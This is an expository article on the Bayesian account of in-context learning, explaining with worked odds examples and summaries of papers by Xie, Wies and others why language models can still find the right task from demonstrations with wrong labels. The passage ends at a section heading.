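# In-context learning with wrong demonstrations: when the right answer still wins, and what the pretraining mixture has to do with it

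## How a prompt with wrong demonstrations can still point to the right task

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt, with the model's weights unchanged. A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) after a stretch of text. Its developers set the weights beforehand, in pretraining, by fitting those probabilities to a huge collection of documents. In-context learning became popular with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, because it let people put a model to a new use without training anything. To sort film reviews by sentiment, for example, a user can write

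```
The acting was superb. // positive
I walked out after an hour. // negative
A warm and very funny film. // positive
The plot made no sense at all. //
```

and take the model's next word, most likely "negative", as the answer. Each review with its label is a demonstration, and the unlabelled review at the end is the test input. The letter k stands for the number of demonstrations (three here) and T for the number of tokens in each.

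Demonstrations can be wrong in several ways. With flipped labels, some fraction of the correct labels are changed to wrong ones, as when a careless annotator mislabels two reviews out of eight. Random labels are chosen without looking at the review. If a coin toss decides between "positive" and "negative", about half will be right by chance (with five possible labels, about a fifth would be). Reversed labels are all wrong in the same way, with every good review labeled "negative" and every bad one "positive". The demonstrations in a reversed prompt are therefore consistent with each other, and they are all correct for a different task, that of naming the opposite sentiment.

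An ordinary classifier trained only on random labels would learn nothing useful. But Sang Michael Xie and Sewon Min reported in a 2022 post for the Stanford AI Lab that language models often do nearly as well with random labels in their demonstrations as with correct ones. So the demonstrations must do something besides teach the model which label goes with which input. The theory shared by most of this literature is that they indicate which of the many tasks the model has already learned is the one the user has in mind.

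### Tasks hidden in the pretraining data

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, treat each pretraining document as the result of two draws. The first picks a hidden task, which they call a "concept", and the second picks text from that task's distribution. One task might be short biographies, which give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that has learned from many biographies will continue "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" with "Polish", because biographies are the most likely source of such text.

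Writing θ for a task, π(θ) for its share of the documents and p_θ for its distribution over text, the pretraining mixture is

p(text) = Σ_θ π(θ) p_θ(text).

The share π(θ) is the prior, the weight of the task before anyone has typed a prompt. Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior, the weight after the prompt:

π(θ | prompt) = π(θ) p_θ(prompt) / Σ_θ′ π(θ′) p_θ′(prompt).

The mixture predicts a label by averaging the predictions of all its tasks, weighted by their posterior probabilities. *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proved that a perfectly pretrained model makes the same prediction, whatever its architecture. The result is close to a tautology, because a model that matches the mixture on all text must also match its conditional probabilities. It leaves open the more important question of how well an imperfect model matches the mixture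 on prompts, which resemble very little of the pretraining text.

There is some evidence on that from small models. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, trained a transformer with the GPT-2 architecture on a synthetic mixture of linear and nonlinear regression problems, where they could compute the ideal Bayesian prediction exactly. With enough pretraining, the transformer closely matched that prediction. After a few examples, it came close to a predictor that is told in advance which kind of problem it faces. The network need not explicitly represent a prior and apply Bayes' rule to do this. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, calls this amortised inference, because the network learns the inference rule once, during pretraining, and each later pass through the network approximates the rule's output.

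Task recognition means using demonstrations to identify a task already known from pretraining, while task learning means fitting a new relation between inputs and labels. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) conclude in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* that, with this kind of pretraining mixture, in-context learning is mostly task recognition.

To compare just two tasks, A and B, it is easier to work with odds:

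posterior odds of A over B = prior odds × p_A(prompt) / p_B(prompt).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If the demonstrations are independent within each task, it splits into a product with one factor per demonstration. In real text they are never quite independent, so Wies and colleagues assume approximate independence, meaning that within one task, the probability of two passages with a delimiter between them is within a constant factor of the product of their separate probabilities. The example below assumes exact independence.

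### Two tasks that differ only in their labels

Suppose the pretraining mixture contains two tasks. Task A is ordinary sentiment classification. Task B has the same distribution of reviews, but the labels are swapped, so "positive" marks a bad film. In each task, the label follows the task's convention only 90% of the time. Documents from A are 99 times as common as documents from B.

Take one demonstration whose label is right by A's convention. Its review is equally probable under both tasks and cancels out of the ratio. Its label has probability 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B, so the demonstration multiplies the odds for A by 9. A wrong label divides them by 9. After k demonstrations, w of them wrong, the odds are

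99 × 9^(k − w) × 9^(−w) = 99 × 9^(k − 2w).

For a prompt with eight demonstrations, this gives:

| Wrong labels out of 8 | Odds of A over B | Posterior weight of A | Probability of the right label for a new review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 billion | nearly 1 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.0000023 | nearly 0 | 0.10 |

Five wrong labels out of eight leave A just ahead, and a sixth puts B far in front. What happens to accuracy depends on how one measures it. The usual measure is zero-one loss, the share of test inputs on which the predicted label ŷ is wrong:

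L = P(ŷ(x) ≠ y).

No predictor can get this loss below the Bayes error, which is 1 − E[max_y p_A(y | x)] when the test reviews come from A. Here the Bayes error is 10%, because a tenth of A's own labels go against its convention. The loss stays at exactly 10% with up to five wrong labels, then jumps to 90%.

The margin shrinks sharply before the predicted label changes. It is the probability of the best label minus that of a rival for the same input, p(y_best | x) − p(y_rival | x). Task A alone has a margin of 0.8. The averaged prediction still has a margin of 0.78 with four wrong labels, but only 0.08 with five. An experimenter who recorded only accuracy would see no change until the sixth wrong label.

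A stays ahead as long as wrong labels outnumber right ones by no more than two. Taking natural logarithms lets us add the evidence instead of multiplying it, with the result measured in nats. The prior contributes ln 99, about 4.6 nats, in A's favor, and each label contributes ln 9, about 2.2 nats, for or against A. The margin of two stays the same however long the prompt is. A still leads when both labels in a prompt of two are wrong, but B leads when all three are wrong in a prompt of three. In a prompt of a hundred, A still leads with 51 wrong labels. For A to lead after a prompt of eight wrong labels, its documents would have to outnumber B's by more than 43 million to one. The true ratio for text on the web is hard to guess.

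Noisier labels in pretraining also make the labels in a prompt weaker evidence. If both corpora followed their conventions only 60% of the time, each label would shift the odds by a factor of 1.5 instead of 9, and A would still be favored, with odds of about 3.9, after eight wrong labels out of eight. However, the Bayes error would be 40%.

Now let the errors fall at random. Someone starts with correct labels and flips each one with probability r. The average gain for A per demonstration is then

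(1 − r) ln 9 − r ln 9 = (1 − 2r) ln 9.

Each demonstration adds an average of 2.2 nats of evidence for the right task when no labels are flipped, 1.1 when a quarter are flipped, and 0.44 when 40% are flipped. A longer prompt therefore helps on average, despite its errors, as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. If more than half are flipped, each added demonstration favors the wrong task on average, and enough of them will outweigh any prior. At a flip rate of 60%, it takes about ten demonstrations to cancel the prior's 4.6 nats.

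A flip rate of 10% gives the same mix of right and wrong labels that A produces unaided. The average gain is then 0.8 ln 9, about 1.76 nats, and this number has a name. It is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) from A to B, the average log likelihood ratio in favour of the true task per demonstration:

KL(A ‖ B) = E_A[ln p_A(x, y) − ln p_B(x, y)].

The larger it is, the faster the posterior moves towards the true task. For mixtures of regression problems, Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the extra error from not knowing the task type falls exponentially in the number of examples. The prior odds against the true type appear in their bound as a multiplying factor, and occasional misleading examples cannot outweigh the trend. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) has a related theorem, in which the rate depends on the pretraining distribution. Both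 results assume that the examples come from the true task, so they cover the 10% of contrary labels that A itself generates, but not flips that somebody adds.

Random labels correspond to r = 1/2, where the average gain is zero, so the odds rise and fall from their starting value of 99. With eight random labels, B becomes more likely than A in 37 of every 256 prompts, about 14%. A therefore usually remains more likely after a short random prompt in this example, but only because of its prior, since the demonstrations contribute nothing on average.

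The formula counts only the number of wrong labels and ignores their position in the prompt, which is too simple for real models. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) makes the same assumption about the data, but points out that transformers process a prompt in order and use positional encodings, so the order of the demonstrations can affect their predictions. The thresholds in the table apply to an ideal predictor. A real model might stop giving the right answer at four wrong labels in one order and at six in another.

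### A rival task with different inputs

Replace B by task C: laboratory reports, where "positive" means that a test has found a disease. Film reviews seldom turn up among laboratory reports. Say each review in the prompt is about 20 times as probable under A as under C, which is worth 3 nats to A before anyone looks at the label. Suppose also that C gives neither label more than a 90% chance on any input. A gives even a wrong label 10%, so the most that a wrong label can cost A is ln(0.9/0.1), the same 2.2 nats as before. Every demonstration therefore favours A by at least 0.8 nats, right or wrong:

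ln(odds of A over C) ≥ ln 99 + k(3 − ln 9).

With eight wrong demonstrations, the odds for A are at least 61,000 to 1, before counting the test review, which adds another 3 nats. The prediction for a new review is then correct with probability 0.9, even though the prompt contained no correct labels.

Xie and Min argue in their post for the Stanford AI Lab that the inputs, the set of possible labels, the format and the pairing of inputs with labels are all evidence about the task. Randomising the labels removes only the pairing, and the model can recover that from what it learned in pretraining if the rest of the evidence is strong enough.

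A correctly labelled demonstration can also hurt if its text looks as though it came from somewhere else. For example, a film review in the clipped style of a laboratory report might be 20 times as probable under C as under A. Its correct label adds at most 2.2 nats of evidence for A, but its wording adds 3 nats for C, so the demonstration as a whole pushes the posterior towards C. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that real models can behave like this. They altered the inputs of demonstrations while keeping every label correct for the altered input, and some of these demonstrations lowered accuracy. They attribute this to a shift in the mixture of evidence the model relies on.

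The 61,000 to 1 figure is less reassuring than it seems because it depends on B's absence. If all three tasks are in the mixture, C drops out after a few reviews and the labels decide between A and B exactly as before, so eight reversed labels again make B the more likely task. The result therefore depends on the closest competing task. If pretraining contained a task with the same inputs, format and label words but the opposite pairing, and it was not too rare, consistently wrong labels will lead the model to it. Without such a task, those labels cannot point to the reversed pairing. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the general point that in-context learning inherits the assumptions of the pretraining mixture.

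Zhang and colleagues analyze prompts with wrong pairings separately and give a formal version of the same restriction. They show that the error from misidentifying the task still falls exponentially in the square root of the number of demonstrations, provided that the true task is far enough from every other. The distance per demonstration must exceed 2 ln(1/c₀), where c₀ is a lower bound on the probability of any token. Even if c₀ were as high as 0.1, the lowest label probability in the example, the distance would have to exceed 4.6 nats. A and B are 1.76 nats apart, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

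### Prompts that match no task exactly

A prompt with 30% of its labels flipped fits neither A, where 10% of labels go against the sentiment convention, nor B, where 90% do. Most prompts with wrong demonstrations are in this position. For this reason, *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) uses noisy labels as a stand-in for a mismatch between pretraining and prompt. It hypothesizes that labels that contradict the training patterns raise the model's perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under the model), and that high perplexity indicates a mismatch.

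Statisticians call a Bayesian model misspecified when the data come from a distribution outside it, and they have a general rule for where the posterior goes. Let P₀ be the distribution that the demonstrations really come from. As demonstrations accumulate, the posterior settles on the task that minimises

KL(P₀ ‖ P_θ)

among the tasks with positive prior weight. In other words, the closest task wins. For a finite list of tasks the reason is short. The average log likelihood ratio of θ over θ′ per demonstration equals KL(P₀ ‖ P_θ′) − KL(P₀ ‖ P_θ), so whichever task is closer to P₀ gains steadily, and in the end it overcomes any fixed prior. With 30% of labels flipped, A lies 0.15 nats from P₀ and B lies 1.03. The difference of 0.88 is just the earlier (1 − 2r) ln 9.

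*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) gives the standard modern proof, which extends to models with infinitely many distributions. For independent observations from a single P₀, the posterior weight outside any neighbourhood of the model's closest distribution to P₀ tends to zero. The main conditions are that the prior puts some weight near that closest distribution and that the model is not too complex, as measured by the number of sets needed to cover it.

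Once the posterior has settled on A, the prediction follows A, so a new review gets its correct label with probability 0.9, even though only 70% of the labels in the prompt were correct. If the mixture had contained a third task, sentiment with 30% label noise, the posterior would have settled on that task instead, and the correct label would still have been the most likely, with probability 0.7. The distance also depends on the whole demonstration, including the input, so a prompt of film reviews with every label wrong is still closer to A than to C. A task that assigns zero probability to something in the prompt is infinitely far from it. If A's corpus had never contained a wrong label, a single wrong label in the prompt would have ruled A out permanently. For that reason, proofs in this area tend to need a lower bound on token probabilities.

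The rule does not determine which task wins when two are equally close. Kleijn and van der Vaart consider a model containing normal distributions with variance one and means of at most −1 or at least 1. If the data come from a normal distribution centred on zero, the means −1 and 1 tie. They show that under suitable conditions the posterior concentrates around the whole set of closest points. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, had already given an example in which the posterior never settles within such a set. Random labels in the two-task example also produce a tie, with A and B both 0.51 nats from P₀. After a hundred random labels, the prior has lost most of its influence, and B leads A in about 38% of prompts.

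A model's confidence after a prompt full of wrong labels is a poor guide to whether it has found the right task. In more than nine out of ten prompts with a hundred random labels, one of the two tasks holds over 98% of the posterior, even though the labels carry no information about which task it should be. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) proves a related result for a broad class of parametric models. When the model is misspecified, the range of values that holds, say, 95% of the posterior need not contain the best value 95% of the time.

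The closest-task rule assumes that observations are independent, which is the assumption that fits prompts least well. A prompt strings together examples that no single document would contain side by side. In a biography, for example, "German" seldom comes right before "Mahatma Gandhi". These unlikely transitions between examples affect the likelihood of every task, as do the demonstrations. Xie and colleagues had to control this extra noise to prove their theorem for a mixture of hidden Markov models.

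## Xie and colleagues: a mixture of hidden Markov models

The Bayesian account of in-context learning goes back to the 2021 paper by Xie and colleagues. Pretraining teaches a model to continue documents, and nobody designs it to teach the model to learn from lists of worked examples. Xie and colleagues set out to describe one kind of pretraining text precisely enough to prove that a model trained on it would gain this ability anyway.

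Xie and colleagues generate their text from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves among a set of hidden states. At each step it emits a token and then moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. In biographies the states might be "name", "nationality" and "occupation", while the reader sees "Albert Einstein", "German", "physicist". Each concept, or task, has its own transition matrix, a table of the probabilities of moving between states. Each document starts in a random state and follows one randomly drawn concept throughout, so its early sentences are evidence about its later ones. A language model that predicts such documents well must already be inferring concepts during pretraining.

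In a prompt, by contrast, the process restarts for each demonstration, in a state drawn from a separate start distribution (always "name", say), and runs for T tokens under the true concept, θ*. The first T − 1 tokens are the input and the last is the label. A delimiter, such as a line break, separates each demonstration from the next. This produces the unlikely steps between examples noted earlier, such as the one from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", where a biography would go on to an occupation. If such a step has a probability of one in a thousand even under the biography concept, it lowers the true concept's log-likelihood by 6.9 nats at every join, about three times the evidence a label provided in the two-task example. The model can still infer the true concept only if the log-likelihoods of competing concepts fall by about as much.

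### How the proof works

Xie and colleagues assume that the model fits the pretraining mixture perfectly, so it predicts with the posterior-weighted average over concepts:

p(y | prompt) = ∫ p(y | prompt, θ) p(θ | prompt) dθ,

where "prompt" includes the test input. Applying Bayes' rule to the second factor and dividing by p(prompt | θ*), which is the same for every label, gives

p(y | prompt) ∝ ∫ p(y | prompt, θ) exp(k · r_k(θ)) π(θ) dθ,

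r_k(θ) = (1/k) ln [p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*)].

The quantity r_k(θ) is the average log likelihood ratio per demonstration in favour of the rival θ. It is zero for the true concept θ*, so that concept's exponential equals 1 however long the prompt is. If r_k(θ) tends to a negative number for every rival, their exponentials shrink to zero and only θ* is left in the integral.

The demonstrations are not independent under the pretraining distribution, so their likelihoods don't simply multiply. Xie and colleagues handle this with delimiters, assuming that certain hidden states always emit the delimiter and that no other state ever does. A delimiter therefore reveals that the process is in one of these states, and earlier demonstrations can affect what follows only through which of these states it is. Given some bounds on the transition probabilities, the likelihood of the whole prompt then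 equals the product of the separate likelihoods up to a constant factor per demonstration. Wies and colleagues assume this kind of approximate independence outright.

Those constant factors are the price of the unnatural prompt, and the proof collects them in two error terms:

ε_delim = 2(ln c₂ − ln c₁) + ln c₄ − ln c₃,

ε_start = ln(1/c₈).

In the first term, c₁ is a lower bound on the probability of jumping to a delimiter state under the true concept, and c₂ is an upper bound on that probability under the rival concepts. The probability that a document opens in a delimiter state lies between c₃ and c₄. The term is small when the delimiter is about equally common everywhere, as a line break might be. In the second term, c₈ is a lower bound on the probability of starting in any given state under the true concept. This term accounts for demonstrations that begin where a document would seldom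 begin.

In the limit of many demonstrations,

r_k(θ) < −Σ_j KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) + ε_start + ε_delim,

with the sum running over the T tokens of one demonstration. KL_j measures how much the prompt's distribution for token j differs from the rival's, on average, given the tokens before it. Xie and colleagues call θ* distinguishable if, for every rival,

Σ_j KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim.

Suppose there are 100 hidden states. At least one must have a starting probability of 1/100 or less, so ε_start is at least ln 100, or 4.6 nats. If c₂ is twice c₁ and c₄ is one and a half times c₃, then ε_delim adds 1.8 nats. Each demonstration must then provide more than 6.4 nats of evidence against every rival concept. At half a nat per token, that takes at least 13 tokens.

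Adding demonstrations doesn't help to meet this condition, because each one adds errors as well as evidence. Longer demonstrations can help, since the errors stay fixed while the sum grows with T. Xie and colleagues tested for this effect in GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a passage-completion test. Five demonstrations of 500 to 600 characters gave 70.7% accuracy, against 69.8% for five of 200 to 300 characters, even though all the test passages were short. Showing the five short ones twice gave 69.6%, so a longer prompt alone did not help. The gain from longer demonstrations was in the predicted direction but less than one point.

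Longer examples help meet the condition only if the added text helps distinguish the two tasks being compared. Tasks A and B, ordinary and reversed sentiment classification, differ only in the label. The distance between them stays at 1.76 nats whether the review has ten words or a thousand, so the condition fails against B with error terms like those above.

Theorem 1 states that if the true concept is distinguishable, then as k goes to infinity the predicted label converges to the most likely label under the prompt's own distribution. The zero-one loss therefore reaches the Bayes error. The test input also begins at a restart, which could change the label probabilities even after the model has settled on θ*. To limit this change, the proof assumes that the prompt's start distribution is within Δ/4 of the distribution that normally follows a delimiter, where Δ is the margin between the best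 and second-best label. The distance here is total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. No label's probability can then move by more than Δ/2, so the best label remains the most likely. The theorem does not bound the error for finite k, but Wies and colleagues later did so for their own setting.

It also doesn't cover wrong labels that somebody adds, since it assumes that every demonstration, label included, comes from θ*. The proof uses this assumption in the bound with ε_start, which holds because a demonstration in the prompt differs from one generated by θ* only in its starting state. If somebody flips the labels, the last token differs too, and neither error term accounts for that difference.

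### Concepts too close to tell apart

Some rivals will often fail the distinguishability condition. For instance, if concepts form a continuous family, some are always arbitrarily close to the true one. But a rival that fails can do only limited harm, because its total disagreement with the prompt's distribution over T tokens is at most ε_start + ε_delim, and so the limit on its average disagreement per token falls as T grows.

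Two further theorems turn this into a bound on the loss. Theorem 2 assumes that the token distributions vary smoothly with the concept, and Theorem 3 assumes that the test input has a random length. In both, the excess over the Bayes error, with infinitely many demonstrations, is at most

g⁻¹(constant × (ε_start + ε_delim) / (T − 1)),

where g(δ) = ½[(1 − δ) ln(1 − δ) + (1 + δ) ln(1 + δ)] converts a KL divergence into zero-one loss. Xie and colleagues treat g⁻¹ as roughly linear and conclude that the excess error falls roughly as 1/T. That is right for the KL divergence. For small δ, however, g(δ) is close to δ²/2, so the guarantee for zero-one loss eventually shrinks only as 1/√T. A demonstration four times as long would halve it.

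Neither theorem gives a useful guarantee for reversed sentiment. Theorem 2's constant includes the ratio between the sensitivities of the most and least sensitive token positions, which is infinite if changing the concept doesn't affect the words of the review. Theorem 3 averages the prediction error over all positions from the second token to the last, so a model could do well on average by predicting the review's words correctly while getting its label wrong.

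### The GINC experiment

Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset called GINC (Generative IN-Context learning) to test whether trained networks behave like the ideal predictor. Its hidden state combines one of ten entities with one of ten properties, much as "Einstein" and "nationality" together determine the word "German". A fixed table gives the token for each of the 100 combinations. The entity usually stays the same from one step to the next, while the property changes according to the concept's transition matrix. The training set has 1,000 documents, with about 10 million tokens in all, generated from five equally common concepts.

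The prompts contained 0 to 64 demonstrations of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens, with 2,500 prompts for each combination. The correct answer was always the most likely token under the true concept, which makes the Bayes error zero. Accuracy generally rose with both k and T. With 64 demonstrations of ten tokens, the averages over five training runs were:

| Model | Vocabulary 50 | Vocabulary 100 | Vocabulary 150 |
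|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 60.2% | 67.4% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 81.2% | 84.6% | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 84.7% | 88.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.2% |

A larger vocabulary makes the task easier, even though there are more possible answers, because fewer hidden states share a token and the model can more easily infer the hidden state from the token. Xie and colleagues also point out that the 12-layer and 16-layer transformers had the same pretraining loss with a vocabulary of 50, yet the larger one was more accurate in context. The evidence for this difference is weak, because the 95% intervals are ±7.1 and ±3.4 points and the advantage disappears with a vocabulary of 150.

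In-context learning failed under three changes. Transformers pretrained on a single concept gained nothing from extra demonstrations. Transformers pretrained on random transitions also failed, although they had seen every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. A normally pretrained model could not handle prompts from five concepts absent from its pretraining. So demonstrations in GINC allow task recognition but not task learning.

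Accuracy depended heavily on the order of the demonstrations. Xie and colleagues tested the 4-layer transformer on all 24 orders of ten sets of four demonstrations, and accuracy varied by 10 to 40 points within a set. In a variant with twelve concepts, accuracy was lower with the first few demonstrations than with none. Lin and Lee later modelled this kind of early rise in error.

The best model in the table is the LSTM, an older network that reads one token at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size. Its advantage seems to depend on there being only five concepts. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) generated a new hidden Markov model for every training sequence and put its parameters at the start of the sequence. A small transformer's uncertainty matched that of the exact posterior to within 0.0001 bits, and to within 0.03 bits on sequences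 two and a half times as long as any in training. In a separate comparison of architectures, the LSTM was off by 0.41 bits and a transformer by 0.05. An LSTM can presumably store five fixed transition matrices in its weights, but here it had to apply a matrix it had just read. The experiment shows that a transformer can do exact Bayesian updating on this kind of process. It is less informative about finding the concept, because the network was given the process's parameters and only had to track its hidden state.

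### Whether real models are Bayesian

The strongest challenge to the theory comes from Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*. They tested a property that Bayesian predictions must have when the order of the data carries no information. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a coin and gives heads a 60% chance on flip 51. Now let the model make up flips 51 to 99 itself and ask it about flip 100. The answer will vary with the flips it made up, but over many repetitions it must average 60%, because invented flips contain no news about the coin. In symbols,

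p(Z_{n+1} = z | Z_1, …, Z_n) = p(Z_{n+m} = z | Z_1, …, Z_n) for every m.

Statisticians call this the martingale property. It holds for any Bayesian model that treats the flips as independent once the coin's bias is known, because both sides then equal the same average over the posterior for the bias.

Falck and colleagues gave several models 50 coin flips and had them generate more. When the models generated 25 flips, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reference model, though GPT-4 was the main exception. When they generated 100, they fell outside that range more often. On numbers from a normal distribution, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on a made-up medical task in ordinary language. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also shrank more slowly with extra data than Bayesian learning would predict. Falck and colleagues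 conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

The conclusion holds for exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data (data whose order is irrelevant), but it bears less directly on the hidden Markov theory, in which order matters. An exact Bayesian predictor for GINC would expect the next token to depend on the last one, so it would fail the martingale test too. But if the pretraining mixture also contained documents of plain coin flips, 50 flips should be enough to move most of the posterior onto them, and the martingale property should then hold approximately. Some of the failures may also come from later training, which the theory doesn't cover. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on the coin flips than the largest GPT-3, and Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, could be the reason.

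A model can also be close to Bayesian without being exactly so, and Wakayama and Suzuki make that difference measurable. For regression with squared loss, they split the error of any predictor into two parts:

error = Bayes gap + posterior variance.

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the ideal Bayesian one. The posterior variance is the error that even the ideal predictor makes because the demonstrations leave the task uncertain. More pretraining can reduce only the first part. For N pretraining prompts with p examples each, and a simplified transformer with m learned features, they bound the gap, up to constants and logarithms, by

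m^(−2a/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N,

where d is the dimension of one example and a measures how smoothly the ideal prediction varies with the prompt. In their experiments with a GPT-2 architecture, a formula of this shape in p and N explained 91% of the variation in the measured gap. Formulas with N or p alone explained 3% and 2%.

The second part contains the exponentially shrinking cost of not knowing the task type, mentioned earlier. With M types, of which the true one has prior weight π*, that cost after k examples is at most

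5B² [ ((1 − π*)/π*) e^(−Dk/2) + (M − 1) e^(−Ck) ].

B bounds the size of the functions, and D is the smallest average evidence per example against a wrong type. C also depends on how much that evidence varies. If D were 1.76 nats and the prior odds were 99 to 1 against the true type, the first term in the brackets would fall below 1 at the sixth example.

Wakayama and Suzuki also bound how much the Bayes gap can change when the inputs in a prompt differ from those in pretraining. The change is at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the two prompt distributions, which is the average distance one must move probability to turn one into the other. The bound would cover film reviews about unfamiliar subjects but not flipped labels, because the theorem assumes that the tasks and the label noise stay the same.

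This only partly answers Falck and colleagues. It explains why a network trained on finite data should fall short of the Bayesian ideal and why the gap should shrink. But the simplified transformer in the bound averages its demonstrations before using them, so their order cannot affect it. The bound therefore does little to explain order effects in real language models. Nobody can compute the Bayes gap of those models on natural text, because nobody knows the mixture.

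Experiments with known answers have had mixed results. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that language models broadly update as Bayes' rule requires on biased coins, and that their errors come mostly from a poor prior. In *BayesBench* (2026), the models' predictions usually moved in the right direction over 100 flips, but smaller models often stayed too close to even odds, and larger ones often became far too sure. A poor prior can't easily explain that overconfidence, since 100 flips should outweigh most priors.

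Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models an explicit prior over eight invented protein classes and everything needed to compute the posterior from experimental results. Without a reasoning mode, all five models strayed far from the correct answer, and ended up giving the true class over 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. With reasoning switched on, recent models came close to the exact posterior. This is weak support for the theory of Xie and colleagues, because a reasoning model can write out Bayes' rule and do the sums as a person would. The failures without reasoning aren't decisive evidence against the theory, because it predicts that a model will continue text as its pretraining mixture would, not that it can compute a posterior from a prior stated in the prompt.

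Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reply to the martingale objection by asking how much the violations cost. They prove that the average extra log loss from using one order of the demonstrations equals the extra loss of a predictor that averages over orders, plus a term that is never negative. Order sensitivity thus always has a price, but the price may be low. After 256 binary observations, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model lost 0.020 bits per prediction relative to the Bayesian ideal, and the 14-billion-parameter version 0.011 bits. (Both figures are for predictions mixed with 1% of a uniform guess, which prevents extreme losses.)

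When a prompt contains wrong labels, even a loss this small can change the answer. In the earlier example with five wrong labels out of eight, the ideal predictor gives the right label a probability of 0.54. A model that gave it 0.49 would answer wrongly, even though it would lose only about 0.007 bits on average, less than either Qwen model lost.

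## Wies, Levine and Shashua: how many demonstrations are enough

Xie and colleagues proved their theorem for infinitely many demonstrations, but a real prompt might have eight. Wies and colleagues gave the first bound for a finite number. Their result applies to any mixture of tasks that meets certain conditions, not only to hidden Markov models, and it allows for a model that has learned the mixture imperfectly. With plausible-looking constants, the bound is 163 demonstrations, far more than people need in practice. Most of the excess comes from a few loose steps in the proof, and later work has found ways to avoid several of them.

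### Learning without changing the weights

The starting point is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner receives random examples and chooses a rule for labelling new ones. A finite sample rarely determines the best rule exactly and is occasionally badly unrepresentative, so the definition allows for both. With probability at least 1 − δ ("probably"), the chosen rule's error must be within ε of the best achievable ("approximately correct"). The number of examples needed to guarantee this is the sample complexity. If δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.02, at least 95% of random samples of that size must lead to a rule whose error is within two percentage points of the best achievable.

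A language model receives examples at two stages, and only the first changes its weights. The definition that Wies and colleagues propose therefore has two sample sizes, n pretraining documents and k demonstrations. A set of tasks is in-context learnable after pretraining on a given mixture if there are two functions, m_pre and m_demo, such that

L − Bayes error ≤ ε whenever n > m_pre(ε, δ) and k > m_demo(ε, δ),

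with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of documents and demonstrations. L is the zero-one loss of the label that the frozen model rates most probable after the prompt. On task A, ordinary sentiment classification with a Bayes error of 10%, an ε of 0.02 would allow an error of 12%. One frozen model has to achieve this on every task in the set.

The definition of *efficient* learning changed between versions of the paper. In the preprint that Wies and colleagues posted in March 2023, the number of demonstrations and the number of pretraining documents must both be polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ. In the version published at NeurIPS, they must be polynomial in ln(1/ε), ln(1/δ) and the logarithm of the number of tasks. This is much stricter, since going from an ε of 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies 1/ε by 100 but ln(1/ε) by only 3. The number of demonstrations meets the stricter standard, but the number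 of pretraining documents may not, because the paper's first assumption only makes it polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ.

### The four assumptions

That first assumption says that pretraining works. Given enough documents, the model f satisfies

|p(next token | text) − f(next token | text)| < ε

with probability at least 1 − δ, for every possible text of every length. A text that practically never occurs in pretraining counts as much as a common one, and few-shot prompts are texts of that kind. So the assumption settles in advance the question of how well a real model matches the mixture on prompts.

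The second assumption is approximate independence. Writing ⏎ for the delimiter, there is a constant c₁, at most 1, such that for every task θ and any two passages s₁ and s₂,

c₁ ≤ p_θ(s₁⏎) p_θ(s₂) / p_θ(s₁⏎s₂) ≤ 1/c₁.

If c₁ is 1, the passages are exactly independent. If it is 0.9, the first passage can raise the probability of the second by at most 11% or lower it by at most 10%.

Third, every task gives every token a probability above some floor c₂ > 0, whatever text comes before it. This floor keeps the unusual transitions in a prompt from ruling out every task. Finally, every task has a prior of at least c₃ > 0, so the mixture contains at most 1/c₃ tasks.

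Demonstrations can affect the model's prediction even if they are approximately independent within each task, because that assumption doesn't make them independent across the mixture of tasks. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Flips of a given coin are independent. But for a coin drawn at random from the bag, the chance of heads is 50%, while the chance of two heads in a row is (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or 41%, instead of the 25% it would be if the flips were independent. The first flip gives evidence about which coin was drawn, as a demonstration does about the task.

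### How the rival tasks lose weight

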